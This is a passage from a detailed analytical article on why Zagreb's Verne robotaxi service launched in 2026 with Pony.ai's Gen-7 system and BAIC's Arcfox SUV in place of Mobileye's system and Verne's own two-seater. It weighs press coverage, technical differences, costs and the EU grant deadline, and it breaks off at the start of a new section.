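| Fleet operator | Verne | Verne |
| Ordering a ride | Verne's app | Verne's app and Uber's |
| Start in Zagreb | 2026 | "Soon" |
| Outside investment | None mentioned | Uber "intends to invest" |

The table shows that the plan for opening the Zagreb service had changed. It doesn't show whose technology would drive Verne's own car, and Mobileye's absence from the release is weak evidence on that question. Pony.ai distributed the release and had little reason to advertise a competitor in it. The release was also about a service using the Arcfox, in which Mobileye had no part. It would probably have looked much the same whether Verne had ended its agreement with Mobileye, suspended it or left it fully in force.

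The public terms of the two deals don't exclude each other either, since neither the 2024 releases nor the new one mentions exclusivity. Verne could in principle run Arcfox cars with Pony.ai's system while it prepared a two-seater with Mobileye's. It could also fit Pony.ai's system to the two-seater, since Pony.ai describes its technology as "vehicle-agnostic", meaning not tied to one model of car.

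The release's omission of the two-seater is harder to explain by Pony.ai's priorities. The release ends with a short description of each company, and Verne presumably wrote or approved its own. According to this description, Verne is "building the operational layer for autonomous mobility" and has worked since 2019 on operations, integration and regulation. It doesn't mention designing or making a car, though Verne had just built 60 prototypes and had a factory under construction at Lučko.

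This could mean that Verne is changing its strategy to become an operator for other companies' robotaxis. It could also be tact, because a reader who learned that Verne was about to replace the Arcfox with its own car might wonder how long Pony.ai's role would last. In the release, Pejković said that Verne was "bringing together the technology, platform, and operational capabilities" for a real service, which fits either explanation because it could apply to almost any supplier.

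### Who noticed

Croatian coverage on the day focused on Zagreb being first in Europe. Badovinac led with the coming launch and the thousands of cars. HrTurizam.hr's *The first robotaxi in Europe is launching from Zagreb* (2026) and Croatia Week's *Zagreb to launch Europe's first commercial robotaxi service* (2026) opened with the partnership, then covered the division of roles. The Recursive was far more critical and complained that Verne had turned from "a homegrown miracle into a complex integration of global parts". But it also didn't name Mobileye, and wrote only that Verne had outsourced the car's "brain" and begun integrating "established tech from global players", so a reader new to the story couldn't tell that one supplier had replaced another.

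Other Croatian newspapers may have asked about Mobileye, but the traceable remarks came from robotaxi industry newsletters. In the plainest, *Verne, Pony AI and Uber, A Marriage of Convenience?*, published within days of the announcement, The Road to Autonomy observed that there was "no mention of Mobileye anywhere in the release" and described it as the company that "was supposed to power" the two-seater. The newsletter also asked where that car was, since the release neither mentioned it nor showed it in the official picture.

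The Road to Autonomy newsletter credits "a handful of local Croatian media outlets" with reporting a story that others had missed. That story was about the approaching deadline of Verne's EU grant, not about Mobileye. The Croatian outlet Dnevnik.hr had reported on the deadline the day before the announcement, and the newsletter suspected that the deadline had forced the deal.

The Road to Autonomy's observation matches the release, and the newsletter didn't conclude from it that Verne had dropped Mobileye. Ride AI was also careful, writing that it was "not clear what will happen to Verne's own robotaxis built using Mobileye's technology". But Ride AI still assumed a little too much, since perhaps few of the prototypes contained Mobileye's system.

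Juurikas went further on 27 March, writing of a "gut feeling" that Verne was dropping Mobileye as the supplier for its own two-seat robotaxi. He thought Verne might turn instead to Nvidia, the American chip maker, which supplies driving technology to many car companies, or to Pony.ai. He added that there was "no official info yet". His guess about the two-seater was separate from the fact that Pony.ai would drive the Arcfox.

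Someone he didn't name had also told him that the two-seater was "still the end goal" and that Verne would give details later. About three months earlier, Mate Rimac had shown EVwire a lot holding 61 prototypes, one more than the grant required. Neither piece of information supports the gut feeling, since Verne could keep the car and still change its self-driving system.

Juurikas also believed that without the deal with Uber and Pony.ai, Verne would very likely have joined the Chinese company Baidu and Uber's American rival Lyft, and used Baidu's RT6 robotaxi. This is speculation too, though he thought the two sides "might have been at the table together". If he was right, Verne was looking for a finished robotaxi it could put on the road quickly, and its choice of Pony.ai in particular is weak evidence of its opinion of Mobileye.

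None of the three newsletters reports a comment from Mobileye, or an answer from Verne to the question of whether their agreement still stood.

### From a gut feeling to a reported fact

On 26 March, The Next Web contrasted the Arcfox with Verne's own car, which was "still in prototype testing", but did not mention Mobileye. On 8 April, when the service opened, it wrote that Verne had originally planned to use Mobileye's system "before switching to Pony.ai ahead of the launch".

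It named no source for this. Neither Verne nor Mobileye appears to have commented publicly on the end of their partnership in the 13 days between the two articles. The launch announcements from Pony.ai and Verne focused on the new arrangement. *Pony.ai Advances Global Deployment with Launch of Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service* (2026) presented the opening as the start of commercial service for Pony.ai's programme with Verne and Uber. Verne's statement, carried in ICTbusiness' *Verne Launches Europe’s First Commercial Robotaxi Service*, attributed the service to "several years of development" and work with regulators. Verne had spent a good part of those years testing with Mobileye.

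Pejković said in the same statement, "We said we would launch in Zagreb in 2026. Today, we did." Verne met the 2026 target it had set with Mobileye by changing both the car and its self-driving system.

The Next Web could have written that sentence without an unnamed source, though it may have had one. According to the 2024 releases, the service planned for Zagreb in 2026 would use Mobileye Drive, but the cars that opened the service had Pony.ai's Gen-7 system. If "switching" refers to the service, as the surrounding sentences suggest, the statement is accurate. It isn't evidence that Verne had cancelled its agreement with Mobileye or chosen Pony.ai for the two-seater.

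The same article describes the Arcfox as "understood to be a bridging arrangement" until the two-seater is ready for production, again without naming a source. On the same day, Juurikas (2026), in *Verne robotaxi service launches for PUBLIC in Zagreb with 9 robotaxis*, said the two-seater was still the end goal. If the Arcfox is a stopgap, the car that replaces it won't necessarily use the same driving system.

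The phrase "ahead of the launch" also does not specify when Verne made the decision. Pony.ai's cars were already on Zagreb's streets by 26 March, and the companies must have needed time before that to negotiate, ship the cars and prepare the tests. Verne therefore probably decided by the beginning of 2026, possibly while it was still finishing the prototypes.

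## Pony.ai's driving system and the car that carries it

Pony.ai develops driving systems for taxis and lorries and runs its own robotaxi service in China. James Peng, its chief executive, co-founded the company in 2016, and it has headquarters in Guangzhou and Fremont, California, according to The Robot Report. It put its first fleet on public roads in Guangzhou in February 2018, with safety operators on board. Its shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, so it has to publish accounts and a long description of its business. Most of what outsiders know about the Gen-7 system comes from these documents and from press releases, in which Pony.ai presents it favourably.

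### How Gen-7 works

Pony.ai unveiled Gen-7 at the Shanghai motor show in April 2025, in cars by Toyota and the Chinese makers BAIC and GAC. According to Gasgoo's *Pony.ai unveils Gen-7 Robotaxi at 2025 Hong Kong Auto Expo*, the system has 34 sensors: 14 cameras, nine lidars, four radars, four microphones, two sensors for driving through water, and one set of collision sensors that Pony.ai counts as a single unit. The lidars are on the roof and sides of the car. Together, the 34 sensors cover the car's whole surroundings and can detect some objects up to 650 metres away. The car works out its position by combining satellite signals and motion-sensor data with a detailed map.

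The computer contains four Nvidia Orin-X chips and can carry out about 1,000 trillion operations a second. Pony.ai designed the system to last ten years or 600,000 kilometres, an average of about 160 kilometres a day. Its parts are "automotive-grade", meaning they are built to withstand years of heat, cold and vibration in a car.

The perception software relies on sensor fusion, which Mobileye rejects for its own system. Fusion can help detect an object that each sensor picks up only faintly, because several weak signals may add up to a clear one. But Pony.ai then can't argue, as Mobileye does, that the failure rates of two separate subsystems can be multiplied, so it has to show in some other way that serious failures are rare.

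The next stage, prediction, assigns each vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian several possible paths, each with a probability. The planning software then looks for a manoeuvre that works well for the likely paths and leaves a way out if the worst one happens. It also accounts for how the robotaxi's own movements affect other people. At a left turn across traffic, for example, an oncoming driver may slow down if the robotaxi edges forward but speed up if it hesitates, so the software compares combinations of moves by both vehicles. Pony.ai uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on one another, for this step. Its engineers also add some fixed, common-sense rules, such as that a pedestrian usually moves no faster than 10 metres a second.

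Pony.ai trains much of this software in a simulator called PonyWorld. The company argues in its *Annual Report 2025* that a system trained only on recordings of human drivers can't become much better than they are. In PonyWorld, the software learns by practising instead. The simulator generates a scene, such as a child running into the road, and simulated road users react to what the robotaxi does. A scoring system rates the result for safety, comfort and efficiency, and the software changes its behaviour to score higher. People also rate examples of its driving, and their ratings help set the scores.

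Pony.ai estimates that PonyWorld can generate more than ten billion miles of driving a week. At 20 miles per hour, that is more than 500 million hours, far above the roughly 30 million failure-free hours needed to prove Weast's target of 10 million hours between failures. But simulated hours aren't equivalent to hours on the road. If the simulator leaves out a fault that real sensors have, or its simulated drivers behave differently from those in Zagreb, running it for longer won't reveal the resulting problems.

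### Backups and help from a distance

Gen-7 has two fallback modes. In the first, which Pony.ai calls the degraded safe mode, the car drives to a safe place and stops. In the second, for faults too serious for that, the car stops in its lane without hitting anything. Both modes run on equipment that is physically separate from the main system and has its own sensors and computers. A second power supply takes over if the first fails.

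This answers part of Mobileye's objection to sensor fusion, since the car can still stop if its main perception system breaks down. But this helps only if the car detects the failure. A broken lidar is easy to identify, but a main system that has missed a pedestrian may appear to be working normally.

Remote assistants watch the cars from a control room. When a car can't handle a closed road or a bad traffic jam, an assistant can suggest another route or tell it to pull over, but the car does all the steering and braking. One assistant can watch several cars, which saves labour. Because assistants don't drive the cars, a lost connection matters less than it would with remote driving, but they also can't prevent a crash that is a second away.

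### The cost of the equipment

Pony.ai says Gen-7's parts cost 70% less than the previous generation's. The Robot Report adds that the cost of the computing equipment fell by 80% and that of the solid-state lidars, which have few or no moving parts, by 68%. Peng told reporters that Pony.ai's new robotaxis cost 20% to 30% less than those of Waymo, the American market leader, according to TechNode (2025). He gave no exact figures. TechNode puts the production cost of a Waymo car between $100,000 and $200,000, so his comparison is of very little use for estimating the price of a Gen-7 car.

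The purchase price matters a great deal to Verne because it owns its fleet, but the price it pays is not public. A 70% cut in the cost of parts doesn't necessarily lower the price for customers by 70%.

### The Arcfox Alpha T5

The Alpha T5 is an electric SUV from Arcfox, a brand of the Beijing car maker BAIC. The version sold to private buyers has five seats, is 4.69 metres long and has a range of up to 660 kilometres on the Chinese test cycle, according to CarNewsChina's *ArcFox Alpha T5*. The cheapest version listed there costs about $17,000 in China. Pony.ai's robotaxi may differ in range, weight and equipment. Pony.ai and BAIC developed it together, with backup steering, braking and power, and had built 300 by October 2025.

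Unlike Verne's two-seater, the Alpha T5 has a steering wheel and pedals, so a company can introduce its driving system in stages, starting with a safety operator in the car. The operator prevents crashes while the software is still imperfect, and the engineers learn what to correct each time the operator takes over. China's largest cities also issue permits in stages. A developer first tests with an operator, then carries passengers for free, and then charges fares. It needs further permits to do the same without the operator. At each stage, the authorities consider factors such as the distance driven and how often operators had to take over.

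Verne and Pony.ai also introduced the Zagreb service in stages. They opened it with safety operators. By 10 September, they had begun driverless trials with passengers, according to *Pony.ai, Verne begin fully driverless Robotaxi passenger trials in Zagreb* (Sia, 2026).

The two-seater as Verne designed it couldn't start service with an operator on board. The operator would have taken one of the two seats and could have done little except stop the car with the switch between the seats. Stopping is often the right reaction, but not on tram tracks with a tram approaching, or when only steering can prevent a crash. Verne could have fitted temporary controls to some prototypes for testing, but to carry the public with an operator it would have needed a different version of the car, with its own approval and room for only one passenger.

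This limitation came from Verne's car, not Mobileye's driving system. Volkswagen's self-driving van, the ID. Buzz AD, also uses Mobileye Drive but keeps controls for a human (Fung, *Volkswagen ID. Buzz AD robotaxi ready for sale from 2026*). Mobileye reported in its second-quarter 2026 results that MOIA, a Volkswagen company, had just begun tests with members of the public in Hamburg, with safety drivers on board.

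### Pony.ai's record by March 2026

By the time of the Zagreb announcement, Pony.ai was running paid driverless services in parts of Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen. The Shenzhen service began in March 2025, after Pony.ai obtained the city's first permit for such a service in one central district, according to *Pony.ai Achieves Gen-7 Robotaxi Unit Economics Breakeven in Shenzhen*. A permit for the whole city followed in October, and by December the service covered 167 square kilometres, nearly eight times the original area.

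Gen-7's own record was much shorter. According to Pandaily's *Pony.ai Robotaxi* (2025), it went into regular service in Guangzhou and Shenzhen at the beginning of November 2025. That was less than five months before the Zagreb announcement, so much of Pony.ai's experience came from earlier cars.

The fleet grew from 270 cars at the end of 2024 to 1,446 on 25 March 2026. The second figure is the number of vehicles produced, according to a footnote in the *Annual Report 2025*, so some may not yet have been carrying passengers.

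Pony.ai's robotaxis had driven more than 65 million kilometres autonomously by the end of March. At 32 km/h (20 mph), that is about two million hours. If the cars had never had a serious failure in that time and the software had stayed the same, Pony.ai could be 95% confident of no more than one failure in about 680,000 hours. That would be roughly 13 times better than Weast's human driver, but far short of his target of 10 million hours between failures. Neither condition holds straightforwardly, since Pony.ai has changed both the cars and the software over the years, and the total doesn't separate driverless kilometres from those with an operator. The record is good evidence that Pony.ai can run a driverless service every day, but weaker evidence of how safe Gen-7 is.

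### What "covers its own costs" includes

Pony.ai reported that its Gen-7 cars covered their own costs, which it calls "unit economics breakeven", in Guangzhou in November 2025 and in Shenzhen in February 2026. In Shenzhen that month, each car took in an average of 338 yuan (a little under $50) a day from 23 rides, or about 15 yuan ($2) per ride.

The costs in Pony.ai's calculation are charging, maintenance, remote operations, insurance, labour, parking, network infrastructure, and depreciation of the car and its driving system. The list doesn't mention research and development or head office costs. Pony.ai gives no amounts, which makes the claim hard to check.

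Depreciation could determine whether a robotaxi makes a profit. A car that costs 300,000 yuan, a figure chosen only for illustration, would lose about 82 yuan of value a day over ten years, a quarter of the daily takings in Shenzhen. If it lasted only five years, it would lose 164 yuan a day, almost half the takings. Gen-7 is designed to last ten years, but in February 2026 no Gen-7 car had been in service for a full year.

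February also included the Chinese New Year holiday, when cars in Shenzhen averaged 26 paid rides a day, compared with 15 across Pony.ai's Chinese fleet for most of 2025. The holiday may have helped the cars break even that month, but it can't be the whole explanation, because takings per car in Shenzhen reached a new high in March (Caixin Global, 2026).

Pony.ai as a whole was still losing money in 2025. Its operating loss was $261 million on revenue of $90 million, of which robotaxi services brought in only $16.6 million. Its net loss was smaller, at $77 million, partly because of gains on investments. The adjusted loss, which leaves out some of these gains, was 1.2 billion yuan, over 30% more than in 2024, according to Caixin Global. The company can lose money even if each car covers its own costs, because it spends far more on developing the technology.

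*Pony AI, Uber, and Verne Ally on Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service* (Xu, 2026) reports that Peng cited the breakeven in the Zagreb announcement as a sign that the technology and the business model were ready. The Shenzhen breakeven is weak evidence about profits in Zagreb, where wages, fares, insurance and rides per car all differ. The Zagreb cars also started service with safety operators, whose wages are a cost that driverless cars in Shenzhen don't have.

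### Gen-7 and Mobileye Drive compared

| | Gen-7 in the Arcfox Alpha T5 | Mobileye Drive in Verne's two-seater |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 14 cameras, nine lidars, four radars and seven others | Number not public |
| Maps | Detailed maps; who made those of Zagreb is not public | Maps from data that customers' cars collect |
| Car | Production SUV with steering wheel and pedals | Purpose-built car without them |
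| Driverless paid service by March 2026 | In parts of four Chinese cities, with several models of car | None known, in any car |
| Who integrates the system | Pony.ai, with BAIC | Verne, with Mobileye; exact division of work not public |

The two systems differ little in their number of sensors. For the ID. Buzz AD, Mobileye (2024) announced 13 cameras, nine lidars and five radars, a total of 27, which matches Gen-7's combined total for the same three types. Mobileye's brochure from the same year shows only three lidars, so the number evidently depends on the car. A more important difference is how each company uses the sensor readings.

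The biggest contrast in the table is in paid driverless service. In its annual report for 2025, Mobileye describes Mobileye Drive as still in "development, testing and validation" and lists it among products it expects to deploy commercially. In its results for the fourth quarter of 2025, Mobileye said it planned to start removing safety drivers in 2026. A company that wanted to open a paid service in early 2026 could see Gen-7 operating in several cities, while Mobileye Drive had yet to reach that stage. This doesn't show that Gen-7 drives better, and no public test has compared the two on the same streets.

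### What Gen-7 needed for Zagreb

A driving system that works in Guangzhou still needs preparation for a new city. Engineers first drive the streets with sensors and use the recordings to map lanes, kerbs, traffic lights and places where a taxi may stop. They then check that the car can reliably find its position on the map. They also have to update the map as roadworks move and lane markings change.

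Verne had mapped all of Zagreb while testing with Mobileye, but it isn't public whether Pony.ai could use any of that work. According to *Pony.ai Advances Global Deployment with Launch of Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service*, the service opened in an area of about 90 square kilometres, including the airport. The earlier tests with Mobileye covered an area of the same size, so Verne may have kept its plans for the service area and its knowledge of pick-up points and difficult junctions.

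The software also has to be adapted to local traffic rules. Drivers keep to the right in both mainland China and Croatia, which saves some work. But drivers in China may generally turn right at a red light after giving way, while drivers in Croatia may do so only where there is a green arrow. Software that applied the Chinese rule in Zagreb would repeatedly break the law. The perception software also has to recognise Croatian signs, lane markings and emergency vehicles, which look different from those in China.

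Trams can't swerve, and they take much longer to stop than cars. Their ends can swing out in a bend, and passengers may cross a traffic lane to get on or off. The robotaxi has to predict all this, and must never choose to wait on the tracks or to stop there after a fault. Pony.ai and Verne have published little about how they prepared Gen-7 for Zagreb's trams.

Finally, the cars have to drive the actual streets while operators record mistakes and engineers correct them. Volkswagen's companies, for example, tested the ID. Buzz with Mobileye Drive separately in Munich and in Austin, Texas, according to Mobility Engineering's *MOIA's L4 ID. Buzz AVs Starting Service Next Year*. Pony.ai's cars were already being tested this way in Zagreb at the time of the March announcement.

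Pony.ai says its tools have cut the time it needs to enter a new city from six months to half a month. That may be realistic for adapting the software and the map, but negotiations, permits and shipping take more time. Approval could also limit later expansion. *Europe's first truly driverless robotaxi is running in Croatia, on Chinese software* (Popa, 2026) reports that the EU caps its approval of driverless cars at 1,500 a year. The partners had spoken of thousands of robotaxis over the next few years.

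### Changing the system in a finished car

Verne used the Arcfox and so avoided the much larger job of replacing the driving system in a car designed around a different system. Even "vehicle-agnostic" technology doesn't remove this work. The same software and equipment can serve several models, but Pony.ai still developed each Gen-7 car with its manufacturer.

The work starts with the sensors, each of which needs a clear view, a rigid mount, and a way to stay clean in rain and snow. Verne had built its sensors discreetly into the two-seater's body, whereas Gen-7 has lidars on the roof and sides, so Verne might have to redesign panels and glass. The sensors must also be aligned precisely. If a lidar points half a degree away from the direction the software assumes, an object 100 metres away appears almost 90 centimetres to one side, so a parked car could appear to be in the robotaxi's lane.

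Fitting a self-driving system affects much of a vehicle, even when the maker plans for it, as Volkswagen did with the ID. Buzz. Auto Trader describes an extra loop in Volkswagen's factory where the van gets parts including a module of cameras, radar and lidar on a redesigned roof panel, and a computer on the front passenger side. Workers then calibrate the sensors before the van leaves.

A new computer needs its own space, power supply and cooling, plus cables to every sensor. The backup circuits have to take separate routes, or one damaged cable could disable both the main system and its backup. The two-seater is compact, so moving one large component could easily mean moving others.

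The engineers then have to connect the new system to the steering, brakes and motor. They must agree on the format of every command and on what the car does when a command is late or missing. The software must also account for how quickly the car responds. At 50 km/h, brakes that take effect a tenth of a second later than expected add 1.4 metres to the stopping distance. The doors, seat belts and passengers' stop switch need their own connections.

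After these changes, much of the safety evidence is out of date. The engineers have to repeat tests of faults in the power supply, sensors and brakes, and then test the driving on the road. If the body has changed, they may also need new crash tests. Verne's 60 prototypes would still be useful for the parts that haven't changed, such as the battery, seats and suspension.

Pony.ai's schedule gives only a rough idea of how long this might take. Gen-7 entered regular service about seven months after its unveiling, but Pony.ai had worked with the car makers before that, and their cars had room for a driver from the start. Pony.ai is already developing a new computer based on Nvidia's newer Thor chips, according to *Pony.ai Announces New Generation Autonomous Driving Compute Platform*, so a two-seater with Pony.ai's technology might well get Gen-7's successor.

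Verne would have to repeat more of this work if it had got far with Mobileye Drive, but its progress isn't public. It would lose less by changing supplier if only a few prototypes ever contained the system than if the two companies had already tested and validated the complete car.

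## Why Verne changed supplier: stated and inferred reasons

Neither Verne nor Mobileye appears to have publicly explained why the Zagreb service opened with Pony.ai's technology, or said whether their 2024 agreement has ended. Commentators have had to infer the answers from dates and from the companies' remarks on other subjects.

### What the companies have said

Pejković came closest to giving a reason in the March announcement. "Europe needs autonomous mobility that can move from testing to a real service," he said, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. If he was referring to Mobileye, this would mean that nearly two years of tests in Zagreb hadn't produced a service. But a company that had never had another supplier could have said the same thing at a launch. James Peng of Pony.ai argued more specifically that Gen-7's commercial scale in China had shown the technology was ready,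 Quartz reported, but he was promoting his own product.

Verne said more in October, when it invited journalists to ride without a safety operator. In *Volan ostaje, vozača nema*, a report for the Croatian news agency Hina, Mrazović (2026) asked Verne's director of operations, Filip Cindrić, about the company developing its own driving system. Cindrić said it wouldn't, because he expects all such systems to be more or less the same in the foreseeable future. Verne would concentrate on what passengers do during the ride, such as watching films.

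This explains why Verne buys its technology, but not why it changed supplier. It does suggest that Verne, which expects driving systems to converge, has little reason to wait for a particular one and can choose by price, delivery date or the car that comes with it. Mate Rimac had hinted at a similar view in January 2024, shortly before P3 announced its work with Mobileye, so Verne probably didn't invent the view later to justify the change.

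Cindrić was more direct about the car, though he didn't mention Mobileye. He said that for now a vehicle still has to have a steering wheel, pedals and the other equipment a driver needs, and that the rules that would allow the two-seater on the road don't yet exist.

In the summer of 2026, Mobileye still listed the unveiling of Verne on its web page about driverless transport, next to an item from that June. This is very weak evidence that the agreement continues, because companies rarely delete old announcements.

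### How far Mobileye Drive had got

The most obvious explanation is that Pony.ai was ready, with paid driverless services in China, and Mobileye wasn't.

Mobileye Drive was nevertheless on public roads. Mobileye's *From pilot testing to auto-pilot* (September 2025) describes pilots of the first-generation system in Europe and North America and presents them as preparation for a next generation that could be deployed on a large scale. A customer planning a fleet of thousands might take this as a reason to wait or to look elsewhere. But Pony.ai was also working on a successor to its current computer, so Verne would have faced a change of generation with either supplier.

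Volkswagen was the most important customer for Mobileye Drive. Its subsidiary MOIA offers the self-driving ID. Buzz AD van to transport operators. In December 2025, MOIA won Ruter, which runs public transport in the Oslo region, and Holo, a Danish operator of self-driving vehicles, as customers. Mobileye said then that the van was "planned to be deployed" in a larger on-demand service. On 18 March 2026, eight days before Verne's announcement, Mobileye published an article about transport in Oslo's Grorud Valley, for which it had supplied the driving functions.

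Ruter and Holo, two operators with experience of self-driving vehicles, chose Mobileye Drive at about the time Verne was probably turning to Pony.ai. Their choice counts against the idea that the system had failed. It doesn't show that Mobileye could have met Verne's date, because Ruter and Holo were choosing a system for a later stage of their work and hadn't promised to open a paid robotaxi service in early 2026.

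Another difficulty with this explanation is that Verne opened with safety operators on board, so it didn't need a driverless system on the first day. By the summer, MOIA was carrying members of the public in Hamburg using Mobileye Drive with safety drivers. Verne might have been able to run a supervised service with Mobileye's technology in April if it had a suitable car.

Pony.ai's lead mattered more for the next step, which was to carry passengers without an operator. These rides began in Zagreb on 10 September, and Popa described them as Europe's first fully driverless passenger rides. Mobileye also planned to begin removing safety drivers in 2026, but Pony.ai already ran driverless services, and a cautious buyer would value those much more than a plan.

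Mobileye later became a possible competitor to its own customers. In June 2026, Mobileye (2026) announced that it would run its own robotaxi business, starting in an American city in 2027. It would manage the fleet, passenger services and rides, much as Verne does in Zagreb. InsideEVs' *Mobileye, Supplier Of Robotaxi Tech, Is Launching Its Own Robotaxi Fleet* also describes the plan as a supplier's move into running taxis. The plan probably wasn't why Verne switched, since Mobileye announced it almost three months after the Zagreb announcement and said the business would be additional to its programmes with partners. Verne also chose Pony.ai even though it runs its own robotaxis.

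The best evidence would be how often safety operators had to take over from Mobileye's and Pony.ai's systems on the same Zagreb streets. Verne may well have these figures, since it tested both systems there, but it hasn't published them.

### A car that could open the service

The two-seater couldn't have opened the service in April 2026, whichever supplier's technology it used. The Next Web reported that in March the car was still a prototype and the factory at Lučko wasn't yet operating. If Cindrić is right that the rules for such a car still didn't exist in October, they presumably didn't exist in March either.

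Verne may also have been waiting for an approval from abroad. Penić (2026), in *Hrvatska traži 2,7 milijardi eura, otkriven problem s Rimcem*, reported at the end of August that Rimac hadn't received permits from Germany. A manufacturer can apply for EU type approval in any member state, so these may have been approvals for the two-seater, but they could also have been permits for tests or individual parts.

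Prime Minister Andrej Plenković seemed to contradict Verne on this point. According to Avto-magazin's *Rimcu se je iztekel rok* (2026), he said Croatia had done its part for the project, including adapting its laws. Both may be right, because Croatia can allow driverless cars on its roads, but approval of a new vehicle model depends on EU rules.

The car is therefore the best-supported reason for using the Arcfox instead of the two-seater. It explains the choice of Pony.ai less well, because Verne could in principle have used Mobileye Drive in a conventional vehicle such as the ID. Buzz AD. The Norwegian order shows that operators outside Volkswagen could get the van. But Verne would then have depended on MOIA, which runs its own ride service, and it isn't known whether any vans were available for Zagreb by the spring. Pony.ai could supply the car and the driving system together, and its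 test cars were in the city by March.

The switch probably also had a financial advantage. Verne opened with a handful of Arcfox cars, which must have cost far less than finishing the two-seater and starting up a factory. It could begin learning how to run a taxi service before it committed that money. The purchase terms would help confirm this, as would the date when Verne concluded that the two-seater wouldn't be approved in time.

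### Uber's money and Pony.ai's interests

Uber's involvement gave Verne a reason to have cars on the road soon. Verne needed capital, and an investor in a ride service can learn more from paying passengers than from 60 prototypes. In October, Mrazović quoted Pejković as saying that Uber, Kia and a Saudi investment fund were among the existing investors ready to invest more. He said the next funding round would be considerably larger than the previous ones. Uber had evidently invested by then, whereas in March the companies had announced only that it intended to.

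Pejković's figures allow a rough estimate of Uber's investment. He put total private investment at more than €150 million. The February 2024 funding round raised €100 million of this, which leaves about €50 million for all other investments, including any made before 2024. If the total was only slightly above €150 million, Uber had invested at most about €50 million, and possibly much less. Such a sum would be important to a company of Verne's size.

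It's less clear that Uber's investment depended on Verne using Pony.ai's technology. Uber had partnerships with nearly two dozen developers of self-driving vehicles, according to the Reuters report carried by World Auto Forum, so it had no obvious need to insist on one of them. Verne also didn't need Uber's app to launch, because passengers could book only through Verne's own app on the first day. Uber may have introduced Pony.ai to Verne or made a proven driving system a condition of investing. It's just as possible that Verne found Pony.ai first and the prospect of an early launch then attracted Uber. Only the dates of the talks or the terms of the investment would show which came first.

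Pony.ai had its own reasons to want the deal. Roy (2026) noted that Chinese developers were expanding in Europe as they faced restrictions in the United States. The Zagreb service was also Pony.ai's first commercial one outside China, according to The Next Web. AutoConnectedCar's *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* reported that the company wanted more than 3,000 robotaxis in 20 cities and preferred partners to pay for the vehicles and share the revenue. Verne, which owns its fleet, fitted this model despite its size.

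Pony.ai may therefore have offered Verne good terms. But neither supplier's price is public, so there's no way to tell whether Pony.ai was cheaper.

### The argument from the grant deadline

The Road to Autonomy suggested that Verne made the deal because its EU grant was about to run out. The grant period was due to end on 31 March 2026, and without an extension Verne risked having to repay about €90 million. The newsletter understood the grant to require autonomous driving technology, which Pony.ai would provide, and a platform for ordering rides, which Uber would provide. It wrote that "we suspect" the deadline forced the announcement.

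Juurikas found the same end date on Verne's website and asked, but did not answer, whether it explained the timing of the test cars and the announcement.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Dnevnik.hr reports a contract amendment in preparation and a proposed extension |
| 26 March | Verne, Pony.ai and Uber announce their partnership |
| 31 March | Original end of the grant period |
| 8 April | The service opens; Croatian press reports approval of the extension |
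| 30 August | New end of the grant period |

The Recursive also reported in late March that Verne had asked for an extension until 31 August to justify the EU money it had already spent. SAFU explained in tportal's *Što će biti s milijunima za Rimčeve robotaksije?* (2026) that the final date was 30 August.

The one-day gap between the report of the extension and the announcement is only weak evidence of a link between them. People usually ask to extend a deadline shortly before it expires, so almost any deal announced in late March would have fallen close to such a request. Verne also had another reason to announce something in the spring. About three months earlier, it had said that robotaxis would appear on Zagreb's roads that spring, and since 2024 it had promised to open the service in 2026.

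Test cars were already on the streets by then, so if the deadline influenced the choice of supplier, it did so months earlier. This is possible, because Verne had known since 2022 that its last target fell in the first quarter of 2026. But evidence for it would have to come from the negotiations of 2025 or early 2026, and almost nothing about those is public.

*Avto-magazin*, citing the Croatian daily *Jutarnji list*, reported that Rimac told the government in January 2026 that he intended to give up the public money and continue with private funds. If Verne had already decided to do without the grant, it probably didn't choose its technology to keep it.

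This evidence has two weaknesses. It comes from a second-hand account published in September, when Verne was under pressure over the grant. It's also unclear what Rimac meant to give up. Verne had received half the grant as an advance and could still claim almost €90 million. If Rimac meant to give up only the unpaid half, Verne still had the advance to protect, and its request for an extension two months later makes more sense.

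Verne's actions after the grant period ended also count against the idea that it switched suppliers to save the grant. Novi list's *Rimčev Verne ne traži nadoknadu troškova za robotaksije. Morat će vratiti milijune* (2026) reported that Verne wasn't claiming its costs and had justified only €8.77 million, about a tenth of the advance. HRT's *Tvrtka Vern Mate Rimca vraća sav dodijeljeni novac* (2026) reported that it would return the whole sum. Verne might still have hoped in March for a better outcome, so this doesn't rule out the deadline as a motive.

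Pejković told Mrazović in October that private money had funded the whole service and that the grant had gone only into the two-seater. By then he had good reason to separate the service from the two-seater, but he had already made a similar distinction in March 2025, a year before the deadline.

### Could the Arcfox have met the grant's terms?

The deadline argument depends on whether a service using another company's car would have helped Verne keep the money. The Road to Autonomy supports its view by quoting the State aid decision, which gives the project's main objective as "the provision of autonomous mobility services". The newsletter concluded that Verne would, in theory, meet this objective with Uber and Pony.ai, but acknowledged that the decision contained much more than this passage.

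The same passage distinguishes the service from what the aid covers. The stated objective includes a fully autonomous Level 5 vehicle, and the words "covered by the present R&D measure" refer to that vehicle. Buying finished cars from China would not have replaced the work of developing such a vehicle.

The goals still open when the period ended were the accessible vehicles, the free ride vouchers and the special infrastructure, according to Verne's own statement, carried by Glas Slavonije's *Verne: Vraćamo novac ako se u projektu robotaksija nismo držali ugovora* (2026).

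The Arcfox could hardly have counted as one of the accessible vehicles, because BAIC makes it in China and the plan had called for sliding doors and room for a wheelchair. It would have made almost no difference to the infrastructure, which meant Verne's own facilities. The vouchers are more arguable, because Verne could have issued them for Arcfox rides, and an official might have accepted a self-driving car as fully autonomous even with a safety operator in it. But an ordinary SUV would have been of limited use to many wheelchair users, and the first rides without an operator came 11 days after the grant period ended.

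The service could therefore have helped with at most one of the three goals. In October, Index.hr's *Pogledajte kako Rimčev robotaksi sam vozi od Buzina do Tuđmana* made the same distinction in a subheading stating that this wasn't the robotaxi for which Rimac had received European money.

Verne may still have hoped that a working service would persuade the authorities to give it more time, even if the Arcfox didn't count towards the targets. Glas Slavonije reported the approval of the extension on 8 April, the same day the service opened. That timing is consistent with this motive, but the authorities had received the request before the opening and may already have decided. The motive also explains the timing of an announcement better than the choice of supplier, since a service with Mobileye's technology would have impressed the authorities just as much. The extension request could settle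 the matter if it mentioned Pony.ai or the planned launch. A contract showing when Verne and Pony.ai reached their agreement could also settle it.

### A second supplier

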